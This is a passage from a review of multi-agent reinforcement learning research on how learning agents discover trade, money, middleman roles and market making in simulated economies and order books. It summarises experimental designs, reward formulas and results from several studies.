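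Finally, the researchers removed offers. In one version, agents could drop a fruit on the ground, and in another they could give one to the nearest player. After brief exploration, the agents stopped using either action. An agent that drops a fruit gains most in the short run by picking it up again and eating it. An agent that gives fruit away loses unless the recipient gives something back, and a recipient that hasn't learned to trade has no reason to do so. Requiring agents to stand right next to each other to trade was less of an obstacle, and they still learned to use offers.

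### Exchange with a risk of theft

Garbus and Pollack nevertheless trained independent learners to trade by dropping food. Their four agents gather fruits and greens. At each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of every food it carries and receives a reward of 1 if it eats both foods or 0.1 if it eats one. The day lasts 24 steps, about long enough to empty one patch of food. At night, an agent can lose up to 10 reward per step unless it stays in the nine fully lit cells around a campfire. The agents therefore spend every night close together with nothing else to do, often carrying plenty of one food and none of the other.

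For about 45,000 training iterations, the agents waited out the night without trading. Around iteration 55,000, they began to exchange tiny amounts. These grew over thousands more iterations to about nine units of each food in three nights. In four of the five runs, the agents formed two fixed pairs. The partners stood a cell apart, each dropped half a unit, and then they swapped places to pick up each other's food.

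This distance gives each agent time to take its food back if its partner cheats. Garbus and Pollack took control of individual agents and tried to cheat their partners, but every partner recovered its food. Outsiders were harder to guard against, and the researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs. In the fifth run, one agent regularly left some greens for a third agent, then traded with its partner while the third agent collected them. When the researchers prevented this, the third agent got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which animals let others take food because they would lose more by defending it.

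The size of the rewards probably doesn't explain why dropping food worked here and not in Fruit Market, because the ratio of gain to loss is similar in both. Here, an agent gains about 4.5 reward from swapping half a unit and loses 0.5 if a cheat takes that half unit. In Fruit Market, it gains 7 from a one-for-one swap and loses 1 if the fruit is taken.

The campfire seems more important. When Garbus and Pollack reduced the penalty for darkness from 10 to 3, agents stayed out to gather both foods themselves and traded less. When the penalty was removed, some agents dropped food they would never need, but others rarely gave anything in return. The penalty both keeps agents together and discourages them from gathering both foods, so we can't tell from these tests which effect matters more.

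The agents had also learned to trade with particular partners, whereas an order-book trader doesn't need to know who is on the other side. When the researchers kept an agent's usual partner away, the agent sometimes traded almost as much with another agent and sometimes didn't trade at all.

Strangers can also learn to swap safely if they can stop each other from running off. In *Learning to Use Money through Reinforcement Learning*, a student engineering project, Flynn (2023) paired a hungry agent that had a drink with a thirsty agent that had food. On its turn, each agent could place or release a hold on either item or on the other agent. Neither could leave while the other held it or while both held the same item. Populations of two, four and eight agents all learned to swap.

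Ordinary Q-learning had failed at this task because an agent learned only from the immediate results of its own moves and not from its partner's responses. Flynn solved this by crediting each action with everything that happened until the agent's next turn.

### Whether money emerges

No currency emerged in Fruit Market, but its agents had little need for one. With only two fruits, agents in each role already have the fruit that agents in the other role want. Money becomes useful when an agent wants another agent's goods but has nothing that agent wants in return.

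Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy*, studied learning agents in that situation. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an online lecture, rebuilds their simulations. There are three goods and three types of agent, with 50 agents of each type:

| Type | Produces | Wants to consume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good 2 | Good 1 |
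| 2 | Good 3 | Good 2 |
| 3 | Good 1 | Good 3 |

An agent can store only one unit at a time. Storage reduces its reward by 0.1 per period for good 1, 1 for good 2 and 20 for good 3, and consuming the good it wants adds 100. Each period, the agents meet in random pairs and swap goods if both agree. They choose actions using if-then rules and score each rule by the average reward it has led to.

In QuantEcon's run, type 2 agents learned to swap good 3 for good 1, which they didn't want, and then to swap good 1 for good 2. They were using good 1, the cheapest to store, as money. By the end of the run, they held it 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that theory predicts.

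When the reward for consumption was 500 instead of 100, theory predicted that type 1 agents would also accept good 3 in order to pass it on, but they didn't learn to do this. Their strongest rules had them consume whatever they were holding, even if it brought no reward, so they would have used up good 3 before they could trade it. The Fruit Market agents without a hunger penalty had a similar problem.

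In another version, 48 of the agents started with a token that nobody could consume and that cost nothing to store. After 1,250 periods of QuantEcon's run, each type held tokens between 22 and 37 percent of the time. Those shares prove little, because the 150 agents always hold all 48 tokens between them, so the average is 32 percent however they trade. The better evidence is that every type both accepted tokens for goods and gave them up for the good it wanted.

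The tokens did have an advantage, though, because storing any of the goods cost at least 9 per period in this version. An agent could therefore save by holding a token even if no other agent would ever accept it. All agents of the same type also shared one set of rules, and every trade was one unit for one unit, so they had no prices to learn. Some runs that start from random rules end with little trade.

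Flynn tested tokens whose only advantage was that agents kept them between meetings. In every meeting, one agent was hungry and the other had food it didn't need, so barter was impossible. Populations of four and eight learned to swap tokens for food, but a population of two did not. Flynn reports one run for each population size. A hungry agent could offer only a token, and no agent could start a meeting with more than one, so the agents didn't have to choose a currency or discover a price.

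Agents that know about money don't necessarily start using it. In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Rohit and Imas gave each language-model agent one good and had it seek another. Barter worked on a very small scale, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 percent. When the agents could issue IOUs, they didn't start using them as money, although the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible. With money and an exchange for bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted. The agents received both together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

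### What an order book does for its traders

Order books provide atomic exchange, meaning that both sides of a trade execute together or not at all. This probably saves agents the most learning. Garbus and Pollack's agents had to develop their own protection against cheating, which required long nights together. Even the agents in Marimon and colleagues' money experiments could rely on atomic exchange. The Fruit Market tests with dropping and giving don't isolate its effect, because agents in those tests also lost the ability to announce what they wanted.

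Priority for better offers seems to matter more for getting prices to adjust than for starting trade. Without it, ten of the 14 Fruit Market populations still traded, but their prices no longer followed scarcity reliably. That test also required offers to match exactly, which may have contributed to the worse results. An ordinary order book has neither limitation, because it fills the best price first and lets a bid above the ask trade.

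The argument for persistent orders is mainly probabilistic, because none of the Fruit Market tests made offers expire immediately while keeping everything else the same.

Agents need something to trade before they can use an order book. Gather-Trade-Build rewards agents for having coins, which gives them a reason to keep coins they can bid with. An experiment that gives its agents cash, stock and an order book from the start removes most of the obstacles to discovering trade, so it mainly tests what prices they reach.

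## How some agents become middlemen

The marketplace in Fruit Market bought from some farmers and sold to others because Johanson and colleagues had added it for that purpose. In other experiments, some of their farmers began to buy fruit for resale without being assigned that role. In several models of order books, traders also choose whether to post orders that others can accept, which is part of a market maker's job.

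### One price or several

For these experiments, Johanson and colleagues placed three square regions side by side. Nine out of ten trees in the left region are apple trees, and nine out of ten in the right region are banana trees. The middle region has equal numbers of both. Each region starts every episode with two apple farmers and two banana farmers, and every agent keeps its role and starting region throughout training.

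When players could walk anywhere, they traded one apple for one banana across the whole map. Most trades happened in the middle region, although the left region had far more apples. The farmers apparently picked fruit where it was common and carried it to where they were more likely to meet a buyer.

The researchers then separated the regions with walls one tile thick. Players couldn't walk through the walls but could trade with anyone within four tiles, including players on the other side. Apples leaving the apple-rich region now traded at close to three apples for two bananas, and apples entering the banana-rich region traded at close to two apples for three bananas. Almost all trades took place across the walls.

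Walls eight tiles thick prevented trade between regions and created three separate economies. An apple cost a third of a banana in the apple-rich region, one banana in the middle and three bananas in the banana-rich region. The thick walls lowered the total reward but helped some agents. A banana farmer in the apple-rich region earned much more behind thick walls than behind thin ones, because it no longer competed with banana farmers elsewhere. Agents in the middle did best with thin walls, which let only them trade with both neighbouring regions.

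### From farmer to merchant

At first, the middle agents behind thin walls each sold only the fruit they farmed, although they could have bought apples on the left and sold them on the right. To measure how much their location was worth, Johanson and colleagues removed trees from the middle region. With half the trees, the middle agents' average reward fell from 1,797 to about 1,065 per episode. With a quarter, it was still 973, because about half of the agents had become merchants.

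By then, one banana bought three apples at the left wall, and two apples sold for three bananas at the right wall. Suppose an apple farmer sells two apples at the right wall, carries the three bananas to the left wall and trades one of them for three apples. It now has two bananas and one more apple than it started with. Eating the bananas brings 16 reward, and the agent can sell the extra apple on its next trip. Walking from one wall to the other and back reduces its reward by at most 4.5.

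Acting as a middleman is hard to learn because the agent has to give up its favourite fruit. An apple farmer gets 8 reward from eating a banana but only 3 from eating the three apples it could trade the banana for. The agent gains from this trade only if it then carries the apples across the region and finds a buyer.

The table gives averages per episode for the eight middle agents over the last quarter of training. "Own fruit" means apples for apple farmers and bananas for banana farmers.

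| Agent | Own fruit picked | Own fruit bought | Favourite fruit eaten | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple farmer 1 | 48 | 52 | 129 | 900 |
| Apple farmer 2 | 51 | 57 | 140 | 990 |
| Apple farmer 3 | 59 | 24 | 120 | 804 |
| Apple farmer 4 | 69 | 0 | 112 | 748 |
| Banana farmer 1 | 41 | 45 | 177 | 1,289 |
| Banana farmer 2 | 56 | 0 | 138 | 941 |
| Banana farmer 3 | 44 | 33 | 166 | 1,185 |
| Banana farmer 4 | 56 | 0 | 137 | 927 |

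Apple farmers 1 and 2 and banana farmers 1 and 3 became merchants early in training, buying about half of their stock. The two apple merchants earned 22 percent more than the other two apple farmers, and the two banana merchants earned 32 percent more than the other two banana farmers. The apple figure slightly understates the difference, because apple farmer 3 began buying too, late in training. The two early apple merchants earned 26 percent more than apple farmer 4 alone.

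Most of the merchants' advantage probably came from trading rather than from being better at everything. When the middle region had half its trees and nobody resold fruit, the best agent in each role earned only 6 or 7 percent more than the worst. However, eight agents in one population are a small sample.

Banana merchants earned more than apple merchants because of the prices that happened to emerge. A banana farmer got three apples for a banana, worth 24 reward, while an apple farmer got one and a half bananas for an apple, worth 12. Johanson and colleagues see no reason the prices had to favour banana farmers, since each region's population learned its prices through a random process.

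### Why plentiful trees kept agents farming

Agents have little reason to buy fruit that they can easily pick. With the usual number of trees, the middle region averages about 14 apple trees. If each produces two apples every 50 steps, the two apple farmers there can pick up to about 288 apples each per episode. They picked about 195. With a quarter of the trees, the limit falls to 72 apples each. Apple farmer 4, which never bought apples, picked 69, so it could hardly have sold more without becoming a merchant.

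Reselling was also less profitable when trees were plentiful, because prices at the two walls were closer. At three apples for two bananas on the left and two apples for three bananas on the right, the same round trip leaves the agent with one banana to eat instead of two. Many trades were one for one, which leaves no profit. An agent could do better by picking two apples from a nearby tree and selling them for three bananas.

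Merchants also appeared when the middle region had a tenth of its trees. Three of the four agents in each role resold fruit, and the apple merchants bought 80 percent of their apples. This result is less surprising because the region's trees couldn't produce enough fruit to keep four players from going hungry. The experiment with a quarter of the trees is more informative because farming was still a workable alternative.

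When Johanson and colleagues removed the walls but kept only a tenth of the middle region's trees, no agent became a merchant, even though prices on the left and right were very different and any agent could have carried fruit between the two sides. Agents from the middle instead spent their time in the two richer regions, where they could pick fruit themselves. Every role earned more on average than the merchants had earned behind walls with equally few trees, so the agents may not have missed a better strategy.

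The merchants therefore discovered the middleman role through learning, but the map made that role unusually attractive. Its walls confined a few agents between two markets, left them little fruit to pick, and kept all other agents from carrying fruit across.

### Choosing to post or to take

Traders in an electronic order book arrive at different times. A buyer who arrives now and a seller who arrives in ten minutes can trade with each other only if the buyer waits. A trader supplies liquidity by posting an order that rests in the book, and takes liquidity by accepting an order that is already there. A posted order may never execute. *Order flow composition and trading costs in a dynamic limit order market* (Foucault, 1999) describes a second risk, which is that the order is more likely to execute when it has become a bad deal for the trader who posted it. If a good's value falls from $2.00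 to $1.90, sellers will hurry to accept an old bid of $1.95.

Goettler, Parlour and Rajan (2003), in *Welfare in a Dynamic Limit Order Market*, modelled an order book in which nobody has the job of market maker. They published a later version as *Equilibrium in a Dynamic Limit Order Market* (2005). One trader arrives in each period and can trade one or two shares. A share has a common value, which is the same for everyone and occasionally changes, and a private value, which differs between traders because of needs such as raising cash. Each trader acts only once, on arrival, deciding whether to buy or sell and whether to post an order or take one already in the book.

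The model is too complicated to solve with equations, so the researchers used a learning algorithm. For each order a trader could post in a given state of the book, the algorithm estimates the chance that the order will execute and how much the common value will have changed by then. Each simulated trader chooses the order with the highest expected profit, and the algorithm updates its estimates when an order executes or disappears. If six of the first ten orders of a certain kind executed and the next one does too, the estimated chance rises from 6/10 to 7/11. The simulation continues until the estimates closely match what happens.

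The algorithm learns from experience, but it pools that experience into one set of estimates that all traders use, much as in parameter sharing. Goettler and colleagues use the algorithm only to find an equilibrium and don't claim that real traders reach it this way.

The algorithm also has to make traders explore. If they all believed that posted orders never execute, nobody would post any, and the belief would never be tested. The 2003 version starts with overly optimistic estimates, so traders try orders they know little about. A later version makes traders occasionally choose an order that doesn't look best.

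In equilibrium, traders post orders when liquidity is expensive and take liquidity when it is cheap. Prices in the model move in ticks, the smallest allowed price step. When the spread was one tick, 57 percent of orders took liquidity. When it was five ticks, only about 1 percent did, and almost all the rest offered a better price than the best one in the book.

On average, traders who took an order got a price 0.18 ticks better than the common value, at the expense of those who had posted. The traders who posted usually still gained, since they had private reasons to buy or sell, but a middleman without such reasons would have lost money at these average prices. Much of the takers' advantage came from orders that were outdated because the common value had moved. When the researchers kept that value fixed, takers instead got a price 0.07 ticks worse than it.

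### Which traders supply liquidity

*Information Acquisition in a Limit Order Market* (2006), an early version of Goettler, Parlour and Rajan's *Informed traders and limit order markets* (2009), looks more closely at who posts. Each trader can buy or sell one share, and can return to change an order that hasn't executed. Private values are 0.1, 4 or 8 ticks above or below zero. Goettler and colleagues call the traders at 0.1 speculators, because they have almost no reason of their own to trade. They are 30 percent of all traders. When the common value changed by only small steps and everyone knew it, orders divided as follows:

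| Size of private value | Share of traders | Share of posted orders | Share of taking orders | Average time to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ticks | 30% | 68% | 14% | 19.6 |
| 4 ticks | 40% | 24% | 40% | 2.1 |
| 8 ticks | 30% | 8% | 46% | 0.6 |

Time is in units of the average interval between new arrivals. The reason for the pattern is that waiting costs a trader a fraction of its gain. A trader with private value α that buys at price p after waiting for time t receives

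e^(−0.05t) × (α + v − p),

where v is the common value. A trader with a private value of 8 pays 0.48 ticks more than the common value on average and trades almost at once, for a payoff of about 7.3. If it waited as long as a speculator to buy at a speculator's average price, 1.14 ticks below the common value, its payoff would be only 3.4. A speculator with a private value of 0.1 earns about 0.46 by waiting for that price, but would lose almost 0.4 by buying as quickly as the eager trader. Speculators therefore supply liquidity because they have little to lose by waiting and nothing to gain from trading at an ordinary price.

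Speculators were also willing to pay the most for information about the common value, because it helps them decide whether to buy or sell. When nobody else had it, the information was worth 0.78 ticks to a speculator but only 0.02 to a trader with a private value of 8, who would almost certainly buy anyway. The main suppliers of liquidity can therefore be the best-informed traders. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the market maker knows less than some of its customers.

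When the common value moved in jumps of eight ticks, speculators' share of posted orders fell from 68 to 42 percent, and their share of taking orders rose from 14 to 49 percent. After an upward jump, an ask that was one tick above the common value is seven ticks below it, and its owner may not return in time to cancel it. Speculators then profit more from accepting other traders' outdated orders than from posting their own. When only speculators knew the current value, they posted 54 percent of the orders, partly because uninformed traders switched from posting to taking.

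Even without market makers, traders in the calmer market gained an average of 3.73 ticks, or 93 percent of what they would have gained if they had all been present at once. When jumps were large and only speculators were informed, the share was 85 percent. A dedicated market maker could therefore have contributed more in the volatile market, but it would also have faced more adverse selection.

### The same choice with reinforcement learning

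In *Reinforcement learning and rational expectations equilibrium in limit order markets*, Zhou, Lin and He (2025) replaced the equilibrium calculation with reinforcement learning and found that simple learning from payoffs can lead traders to the equilibrium. As in Goettler and colleagues' model, speculators mainly supplied liquidity, and traders with larger private values took more of it. Speculators supplied less liquidity when the common value was more volatile.

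He and Lin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Equilibrium in Limit Order Markets*, studied how learning affects informed and uninformed traders. Informed traders tend to take asks when the asset is cheap, so uninformed traders learn to buy after someone else does. Informed traders exploit this by buying more aggressively and posting more asks. According to an earlier working paper by He and Lin, *Reinforcement Learning in Limit Order Markets*, learning makes uninformed traders supply more liquidity and informed traders take more.

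This can be consistent with the finding that informed speculators post most of the orders, because having information is different from having no private reason to trade. The effect of information also depends on the current price. In the theoretical model in Roşu's *Liquidity and Information in Order Driven Markets* (2008), patient informed traders usually post orders, but take existing ones when the price is far from what they know the asset to be worth. They take when the profit is large because someone else might get it first, but a small profit may not cover the cost of crossing the spread.

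### Merchants, arbitrageurs and market makers

An arbitrageur buys and sells the same good at almost the same moment in two markets with different prices, so it takes very little risk. Johanson and colleagues prefer to call their agents merchants, because the agents are penalized for carrying fruit between markets and may find no buyer when they arrive. True arbitrage was impossible because no agent in the middle region could stand close enough to both walls to trade across them at once.

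Fruit Market agents can't quote a bid and an ask together, as a market maker does, because each has only one open offer at a time. Goettler and colleagues' speculators supply liquidity, but each trades one share and leaves, so none can buy a share and resell it. In the 2003 model, a trader with two shares can post a bid and an ask together, but can't come back to renew them.

Of the three kinds of middleman, only the merchant has clearly emerged in these experiments without being assigned the role. In the order-book models, traders with little reason of their own to trade can come to supply much of the liquidity. These models don't show whether learning agents can become two-sided market makers, because the rules prevented it.

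Models that assign some agents the role of market maker also can't show whether a learner would have chosen that role, though they can show how well it does the job. González Gutiérrez's *Intertemporal Competitive Equilibrium* (2015) added market makers to a double auction with learning buyers and sellers, and gave them specialised information and the ability to hold stock from one period to the next. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Financial Markets* (2025), a student project, only market makers can post quotes, and all other traders can only take them.

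A better test would let speculators stay in the market and trade repeatedly. In the calmer market, speculators with a private value of 0.1 bought at an average of 1.14 ticks below the common value and, by symmetry, sold at about 1.07 ticks above it. An agent that could do both would earn about 2.2 ticks per pair of trades, before accounting for the cost of waiting and the risk of holding stock. If several agents learned to do this, competition would probably reduce the profit.

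## Market makers trained in simulated exchanges

Most researchers who study learning market makers assign the agent that role in advance. The agent has to quote prices in a simulated exchange, and they measure how much it earns and how much risk it takes. Unlike Goettler and colleagues' speculators, it can buy and resell all day.

### What the agent sees and does

*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner et al., 2018) describes a typical design. The agent observes its inventory and how far its quotes are from the mid-price, along with the spread, the latest price change, the volatility, and several measures of whether buyers or sellers are more active.

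The agent then chooses one of ten actions. Nine place a bid and an ask at preset distances from the mid-price. Some of these place one order closer to the mid-price than the other, which can help the agent reduce its inventory. The tenth action crosses the spread to get rid of inventory at once. All bids and asks have the same size, so the agent mainly controls prices.

The obvious reward is profit. For each time step it is

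(a − m) × units sold + (m − b) × units bought + q × Δm,

where a and b are the agent's ask and bid, m is the mid-price, q is the inventory and Δm is the change in the mid-price. The first two terms are what the agent earns from the spread. The last is the gain or loss on the stock it holds.

### Why profit alone leads to large positions

Suppose the mid-price rises by 10 cents in each of four steps. Two market makers quote 5 cents from the mid-price. One of them buys a unit and sells a unit in every step. The other has moved its ask so far away that it only buys, one unit per step. Their rewards in cents are:

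| Step | Balanced agent's reward | One-sided agent's spread earnings | Units it already holds | Gain on those units | One-sided agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | | 60 | 80 |

The one-sided agent earns twice as much, so a learning algorithm would reinforce its behaviour. If the price had fallen by 10 cents per step instead, the one-sided agent would have lost 40 cents while the balanced agent still earned 40. Rewarding profit alone therefore favours the one-sided agent if the price rises in more than two-thirds of the training episodes and falls in the rest. Even if rises and falls are equally likely, an agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to sell stock it already holds, because the expected gain from keeping the stock is zero.

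Guo, Lin and Huang (2023), in *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books*, report that Spooner and Savani's agents tended to speculate and hold large inventories. Spooner and Savani themselves found that rewarding agents for plain profit often made learning unstable.

A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for inventory from the reward. If the penalty is 5 cents per unit held at the end of each step, the one-sided agent loses 5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 50 cents. That leaves it with 30 cents, less than the balanced agent's 40. Spooner and Savani instead counted inventory losses in full but inventory gains only in part. If 30 percent of inventory gains count, the one-sided agent's reward is 20 + 18 = 38 cents when the price rises and still −40 cents when it falls.

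Inventory penalties can go wrong in the opposite direction. An agent that never trades never holds anything, so it avoids the penalty completely.

### From one learner to several

Spooner and Savani trained their agents on the order books of ten securities, rebuilt from eight months of 2010 data. Rewarding the agents less for gains on their inventory produced higher and steadier returns, and the final agent outperformed several simple strategies. The agent's orders could not affect the recorded market, but Spooner and Savani considered this acceptable because the orders were small.

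In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) placed a learning agent among competing market makers. They proved that the most profitable quotes depend on how competitors set their prices, according to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The agent learned its competitors' pricing from its own observations.

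Some simulators now let several agents learn at once. One of them extends ABIDES, a simulated exchange. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (Karpe, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes ABIDES as imitating markets such as NASDAQ, including the delays in sending messages. The existing reinforcement-learning interface for ABIDES supported only one learner. The extension, presented in *ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025), supports several and pauses the exchange so that no agent sees another's action too early.

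The experiments have three kinds of learner. An informed trader knows what the good is worth, a liquidity trader has to buy 1,000 units within 20 periods, and a group of market makers sets prices. Noise traders submit random orders but don't learn. In each period, the market makers see only the total of all orders. Each names a price, and the exchange divides the total among them at one average price. Although the simulator supports ordinary order books, these experiments have no queue of waiting orders.

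Cheridito and colleagues compared a buying schedule that would be optimal for the liquidity trader if purchases moved the price by amounts fixed in advance with buying the same quantity in every period. When the informed trader and the market makers followed simple linear rules whose strength they had learned, equal purchases were cheaper in all 12 settings. In one setting, the average price paid was 50 percent above the opening price with equal purchases and 92 percent above it with the schedule. A trading plan that assumes a fixed market response can therefore fail badly when market makers have learned how to respond.

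The high prices are harder to interpret because of how the simulation rewards market makers. Each receives its share of the order times the difference between its own price and the average price. Suppose traders want to buy 10 units, and one market maker asks 20 cents above the last price while another asks 10 cents above it. The allocation rule gives the higher-priced market maker a third of the order, and the average price is 13.3 cents above the last one. The higher-priced market maker's reward is 3.33 × 6.67, or about 22 cents, and the lower-priced one's is about −22 cents. Under these rules, undercutting a rival is never profitable, and the reward formula doesn't include the good's true value.

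Cheridito and colleagues also report that prices can reach the limits of the allowed range when there is no informed trader. They attribute this to market makers exploiting a buyer that has to buy, but the reward would also push prices toward those limits.

### Learning against recorded orders

Mohl, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, instead replayed a year of real orders for Amazon shares, about 400 million in total. Their simulator runs entirely on graphics processors, which made training up to 240 times faster than with comparable software. In each step, the agents' orders enter the book first and 100 recorded orders follow. Two agents learn at the same time with separate networks. One makes markets, and the other has to buy or sell a set number of shares within 64 steps.

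None of the trained market makers made a profit. They lost about 0.2 ticks on average and mostly chose not to trade, especially when their reward included an inventory penalty. Mohl and colleagues tested one version further, and it did better than a strategy based on Avellaneda and Stoikov's formulas. But this is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that never traded would have lost nothing.

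Mohl and colleagues suspect that one obstacle was that the simulator cancelled an agent's old orders at every step, so the agent usually lost its place in the queue. Agents that had to quote at every step did much worse.

### Quoting at several price levels

Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent more control over its orders and trained it against simulated traders. The agent trades for ten minutes. Every 30 seconds, it divides up to 20 lots (a lot is the exchange's smallest unit of quantity) among the three best prices on each side of the book. It can also cross the spread or hold some lots back. It observes the volumes in the book, recent orders and cancellations, and its own orders' places in the queue. Its reward is trading profit, with stock valued at the mid-price, minus a small penalty for each lot it holds. It must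 close its whole position at the end of the ten minutes.

The researchers created three markets. The simplest has only noise traders, who act at random. Another adds tactical traders, who buy when the book has more volume on the bid side and sell when it has more on the ask side. The hardest also adds strategic traders, who follow a smoothed version of the same signal and so cause longer price trends.

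The table compares the learned strategy with two fixed rules. The even rule places half of the lots at the best bid and half at the best ask. The inventory rule uses the same prices but moves lots from the bid to the ask when the market maker holds stock, and the other way when it owes stock. The numbers are average profits per available lot over 10,000 test episodes, with standard deviations in brackets.

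| Simulated traders | Even rule | Inventory rule | Learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.84 (2.62) | 4.26 (1.59) | 4.66 (1.41) |
| Noise and tactical | 2.88 (2.21) | 1.22 (1.92) | 5.68 (1.03) |
| Noise, tactical and strategic | 0.73 (2.73) | −1.44 (2.12) | 4.99 (1.07) |

Adjusting for inventory helps against random customers, but the inventory rule does worst in the other two markets. Cheridito and Weiss think the rule often rebalances just as the price is moving against it. The learned strategy also leans toward selling when it holds a lot of stock, but it takes the state of the book into account.

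The agent moved its orders away from the best prices as adverse selection increased. Customers filled 60 percent of the volume it placed when the market had only noise traders. When all three kinds of trader were present, customers filled 44 percent and the agent cancelled the rest. Its inventory still averaged close to zero.

Surprisingly, the agent earned more when tactical traders were present than when all its customers were random. This is probably because tactical traders respond to an imbalance in the book that the agent can also see, so it can predict what they will do. The insiders in Glosten and Milgrom's model know something the market maker can't see, so an agent that copes well with tactical traders may do much worse against real informed ones.

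### When a rival market maker knows more

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, the spread widens when more customers are informed. Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, asked whether market makers also widen their spreads when a competitor becomes better informed. A better-informed competitor avoids more bad trades, which could leave more of them for the other market makers.

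The simulated market switches between buying pressure and selling pressure, with an 80 percent chance of staying in its current state at each step. Under buying pressure, more buy orders arrive and the price tends to rise, so a market maker that sells would usually have got a better price by waiting. One market maker receives a private signal about the current state, while the others can only watch that market maker's quotes.

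A background quote represents the rest of the market. Each customer order goes to a quote at distance δ from the mid-price with a probability proportional to e^(−1.5δ). If three market makers each quote at a distance of 1.3 and the background quote is at 0.67, each market maker gets 18 percent of the orders. If one of them moves its quote to 1.0, its share rises to 25 percent. A narrower quote therefore wins more orders, but never all of them. Each market maker's reward is its profit minus 0.01 times the square of its inventory.

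Oberle and colleagues trained three market makers ten times at each level of signal accuracy. At the two extremes, the averages per episode were:

| | Signal correct 55% of the time | Signal always correct |
|---|---|---|
| Informed market maker's reward | 46.9 | 94.5 |
| Uninformed market makers' reward | 45.3 | 39.3 |
| Informed market maker's spread | 2.56 | 2.29 |
| Uninformed market makers' spread | 2.62 | 2.59 |

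The uninformed market makers hardly changed their spread. In this version, the background quote took most of the bad trades that the informed market maker avoided. The researchers then made the background quote widen after bad trades so that more of them would reach the uninformed market makers, but they still didn't widen their spreads. Oberle and colleagues argue that widening would lose too many orders, because a better-informed competitor also quotes a narrower spread. The uninformed market makers instead copied the direction in which the informed one shifted its quotes. When the background quote had only a quarter of its usual weight, they even narrowed their spread by 0.11.

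In a test of the learning method with a single market maker, where the best strategy could be calculated exactly, the trained agent earned 94 to 96 percent of the maximum. Learning was less reliable with several market makers. When an uninformed market maker was replaced with one first trained without seeing competitors' quotes, the replacement earned 12 to 25 more per episode after further training, so the original strategies were not a Nash equilibrium. Learners can also settle on spreads above the competitive level. The replacement's spread didn't respond to the competitor's information either, which supports the main finding.

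The finding applies to a market where customers trade at any price and the total number of bad trades is fixed. It doesn't contradict Glosten and Milgrom, because an informed competitor, unlike an informed customer, never trades against the other market makers' quotes.

### Dividing the work between two agents

Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, tried to fix the inactivity that Mohl and colleagues had found. Lejmi used their simulator with orders from Polymarket, an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. These contracts paid out if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute period. Lejmi trained the agents on four days of these markets and tested them on a later day.

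Removing the option not to trade didn't help, because in an early test Mohl and colleagues' agent quoted so far from the market that nobody traded with it. Lejmi then gave a single agent more information about the book, a wider choice of quotes and a hard limit on inventory. This agent lost less than the original design and chose not to trade in 4 percent of training steps, compared with 19 percent for the original.

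Lejmi also split the job between a quoter, which posts bids and asks, and a risk manager, which closes positions. At first, the quoter received the spread earnings and the risk manager received the later gains and losses. Suppose the quoter buys a contract one tick below the mid-price, which then falls by four ticks. The quoter gains one tick and the risk manager loses four, so the quoter learns to make more trades like this.

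One change was to give each agent 70 percent of its own reward plus 15 percent of the combined result. In the example, the quoter then receives 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25, so it is still rewarded for the bad trade. Another change was to subtract 30 percent of any adverse price move in the five steps after a trade from the quoter's reward. Its reward is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which gives it a reason to avoid the trade.

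The test results follow the same order. The last column divides each loss by the volume traded over an episode's 250 steps, so it is only a rough guide.

| Design | Result per episode (ticks) | Units traded per step | Loss per unit traded (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohl and colleagues' agent | −46.1 | 0.056 | 3.3 |
| Redesigned single agent | −9.6 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| Two agents, separate rewards | −72.3 | 0.112 | 2.6 |
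| Two agents, partly shared rewards | −41.0 | 0.068 | 2.4 |
| Two agents, charge for adverse moves | −5.9 | 0.032 | 0.7 |
| Two agents, both changes and a loss limit | −4.3 | 0.022 | 0.8 |

The better pairs lost less partly because they traded less. They also lost less per unit, so the charge for adverse moves seems to have improved their choice of trades. The difference between the last two designs is too small to mean much, because Lejmi trained each design only once. Both designs made a small total profit in a separate test on 48 episodes, but their average results in the regular tests were still negative. The simulation left out trading fees.

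### What agents learn in different simulations

The most consistent result is that agents learn to shift their quotes to reduce inventory. Cheridito and Weiss's agent did this in all three markets, and Oberle and colleagues' single market maker learned to do it in much the same way as the exact solution. Agents also tend to become more cautious when trades are riskier. Cheridito and Weiss's agent quoted farther from the mid-price, while Mohl and colleagues' agents mostly stopped trading.

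The agent's spread and earnings depend heavily on the simulated market. When Oberle and colleagues reduced the weight of the background quote from twice its usual level to a quarter, the uninformed market makers' spread rose from 2.51 to 2.90 and their reward from 25.5 to 86.4. The spread changed more than ten times as much as it did when a competitor was given perfect information.

How well a strategy performs also depends on the customers. The inventory rule did better than quoting evenly against noise traders, but not against every type of customer.

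### Recorded orders and simulated customers

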